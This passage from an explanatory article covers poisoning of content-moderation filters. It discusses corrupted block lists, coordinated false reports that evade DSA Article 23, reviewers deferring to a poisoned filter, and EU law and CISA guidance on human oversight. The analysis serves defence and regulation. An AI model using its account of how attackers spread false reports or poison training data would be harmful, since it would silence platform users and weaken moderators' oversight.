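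This objection would rule out replacing learned filters with fixed rules, but it is weaker when the rules work alongside a filter. If spammers evade an outdated rule, the learned filter still examines their messages, so the operator is no worse off than without the rule. A rule that blocks too much is a bigger problem, because the learned filter cannot reverse its blocks. When Pal and colleagues used both lists together, the share of messages wrongly allowed fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share wrongly blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Fixed rules therefore suit narrow prohibitions that rarely change, such as those on copies of known abuse images or certain types of email attachment.

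### Attackers can corrupt lists and rules too

A simple rule can still be unsafe if an attacker can change it. In the reporting system that Zheleva and colleagues designed, user reports create a blocked signature once they pass a threshold. That signature looks like a fixed rule, but anyone with enough trusted accounts can create one. LiSA's written rules have the same problem. An operator should therefore ask who can change a rule, as well as whether it came from machine learning.

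Damage to a list is still easier to contain than damage to training data, because a planted entry affects only the items that match it and the operator can delete it. Apple's requirement of two independent sources adds protection, as does having a person check every rule that a program writes.

Expert organisations can also make mistakes. Article 22 of the DSA requires platforms to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", independent organisations with expertise in finding illegal content. If a platform has information that a trusted flagger has sent many inaccurate reports, it must tell the national regulator that granted the status. The regulator suspends the status during any investigation it opens, and can revoke it. A platform that has already trained a filter on those reports would still have to find and remove those reports itself.

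### Reviewers may defer to the filter

A reviewer who usually agrees with the filter may stop checking carefully. CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely too heavily on AI can overlook important information that the AI missed and lose the skills they need when it fails.

Suppose reviewers accept the filter's recommendation without looking in 30% of cases, and make the wrong decision in 5% of the rest. If a poisoned filter recommends removing 1,000 harmless posts, the reviewers will remove about 335 of them:

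1,000 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 335

If the reviewers did not defer at all, they would remove 50. Human review still prevents two thirds of the mistakes in this example, but it is a much weaker safeguard than one would expect from their ordinary error rate.

Operators can reduce the problem by hiding the filter's verdict until the reviewer has decided, much as Uber hides it from the model that labels examples. They can also mix in posts with deliberately wrong recommendations. A reviewer who defers to the filter 30% of the time has only a 0.1% chance of rejecting the wrong recommendation on all 20 of 20 such posts. For the most serious decisions, two people can judge the post separately. The agencies advise industrial operators to train staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. A moderator could do this by reading the whole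 conversation around a flagged post.

### Scale forces automation

TikTok's automated systems removed about 98 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, roughly 540,000 a day. A team that could review 2,000 a day would check fewer than one in 250 of them. If a person had to approve every removal, most prohibited content would stay online for a long time unless the platform had a vast workforce.

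The argument for keeping decisions out of the learned component applies only to those with grave or lasting effects. If one automated removal in 500 would also close an account or lead to a police report, the hypothetical team would have about 1,080 such cases a day, which it could handle. The platform could still hide the posts immediately and let a person decide on the more serious step.

Serious decisions are not always rare, and operators may not know which ones are serious. A filter that hides a post cannot detect that the post contains the only copy of a witness's video. Operators can still limit the total damage from the decisions that remain automated. For example, an operator could set the system to return automatically to the old version of a filter if the new one blocks twice as many posts, and keep the old version running until staff have investigated. This would catch a broad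 attack, but a targeted one would probably stay below the limit.

### What EU law requires of platforms

The DSA regulates appeals more strictly than first decisions. Article 20 gives users of an online platform at least six months to challenge decisions to remove or restrict their posts or accounts. People who reported content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

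This wording lets victims of a poisoned filter get a decision that does not depend on the filter alone. But they must complain first, and supervision may not require a person to decide each case. A platform may still let a classifier make the first decision alone, as long as its statement of reasons mentions any use of automated means. The duty to give reasons does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so if a poisoned filter mistakes a shop's ordinary posts for spam, the platform may wrongly believe that it does not have to tell the shop.

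Article 23 requires platforms to warn people or organisations that frequently submit manifestly unfounded reports or appeals, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. Platforms must assess each case individually, considering the number and proportion of unfounded submissions, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the submitter's intention. This makes it harder to send hundreds of false reports from one account, but it does much less against 200 accounts that each file one, since none of them does so frequently. The article also does not require platforms to remove earlier false reports from their training data.

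Article 15 of the DSA also requires platforms to publish a report at least once a year with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An average error rate can hide targeted damage, as the earlier experiments showed. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from this duty and from Articles 20 and 23 unless they run a very large platform, so the rules would not cover most volunteer-run servers even if they otherwise qualified as platforms.

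### The AI Act and data poisoning

Another EU law, the AI Act, mentions data poisoning explicitly. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. Those that keep learning after release must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs. This would address the drift that can occur when a filter trains on its own verdicts. The article also suggests backup or fail-safe plans to make systems robust.

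However, it probably does not apply to most moderation filters. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or if it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not ordinary content moderation.

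Some related systems do fall within the list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service as high-risk. They also count software that flags urgent emergency calls in a queue, even if a person makes the final decision. A platform filter that detected suicidal posts and alerted the emergency services might come close to these cases. Filters used by police forces or on their behalf can also be high-risk if they serve certain purposes, such as assessing the reliability of evidence, but a platform that filters its own service would not normally be acting for the police. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

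The duties have not taken effect yet either. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. Even then, companies may struggle to work out what the article requires. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in its provisions.

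### Guidance from industrial safety

The clearest official advice to keep decisions out of a learned component concerns industrial systems. CISA and its partner agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs and preparing for its failure. The guidance is voluntary, and "safety" in it means physical safety.

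Some of this advice is harder to follow in moderation than in industrial control, because a filter has no safe state. Engineers can often define one for a machine, such as stopping it, but blocking all content silences people and passing all of it exposes them to abuse. An operator therefore has to choose a fallback for each kind of content. For example, an email provider might hold unknown program files until it has restored a trusted filter, but deliver plain-text messages from people the recipient has written to before.
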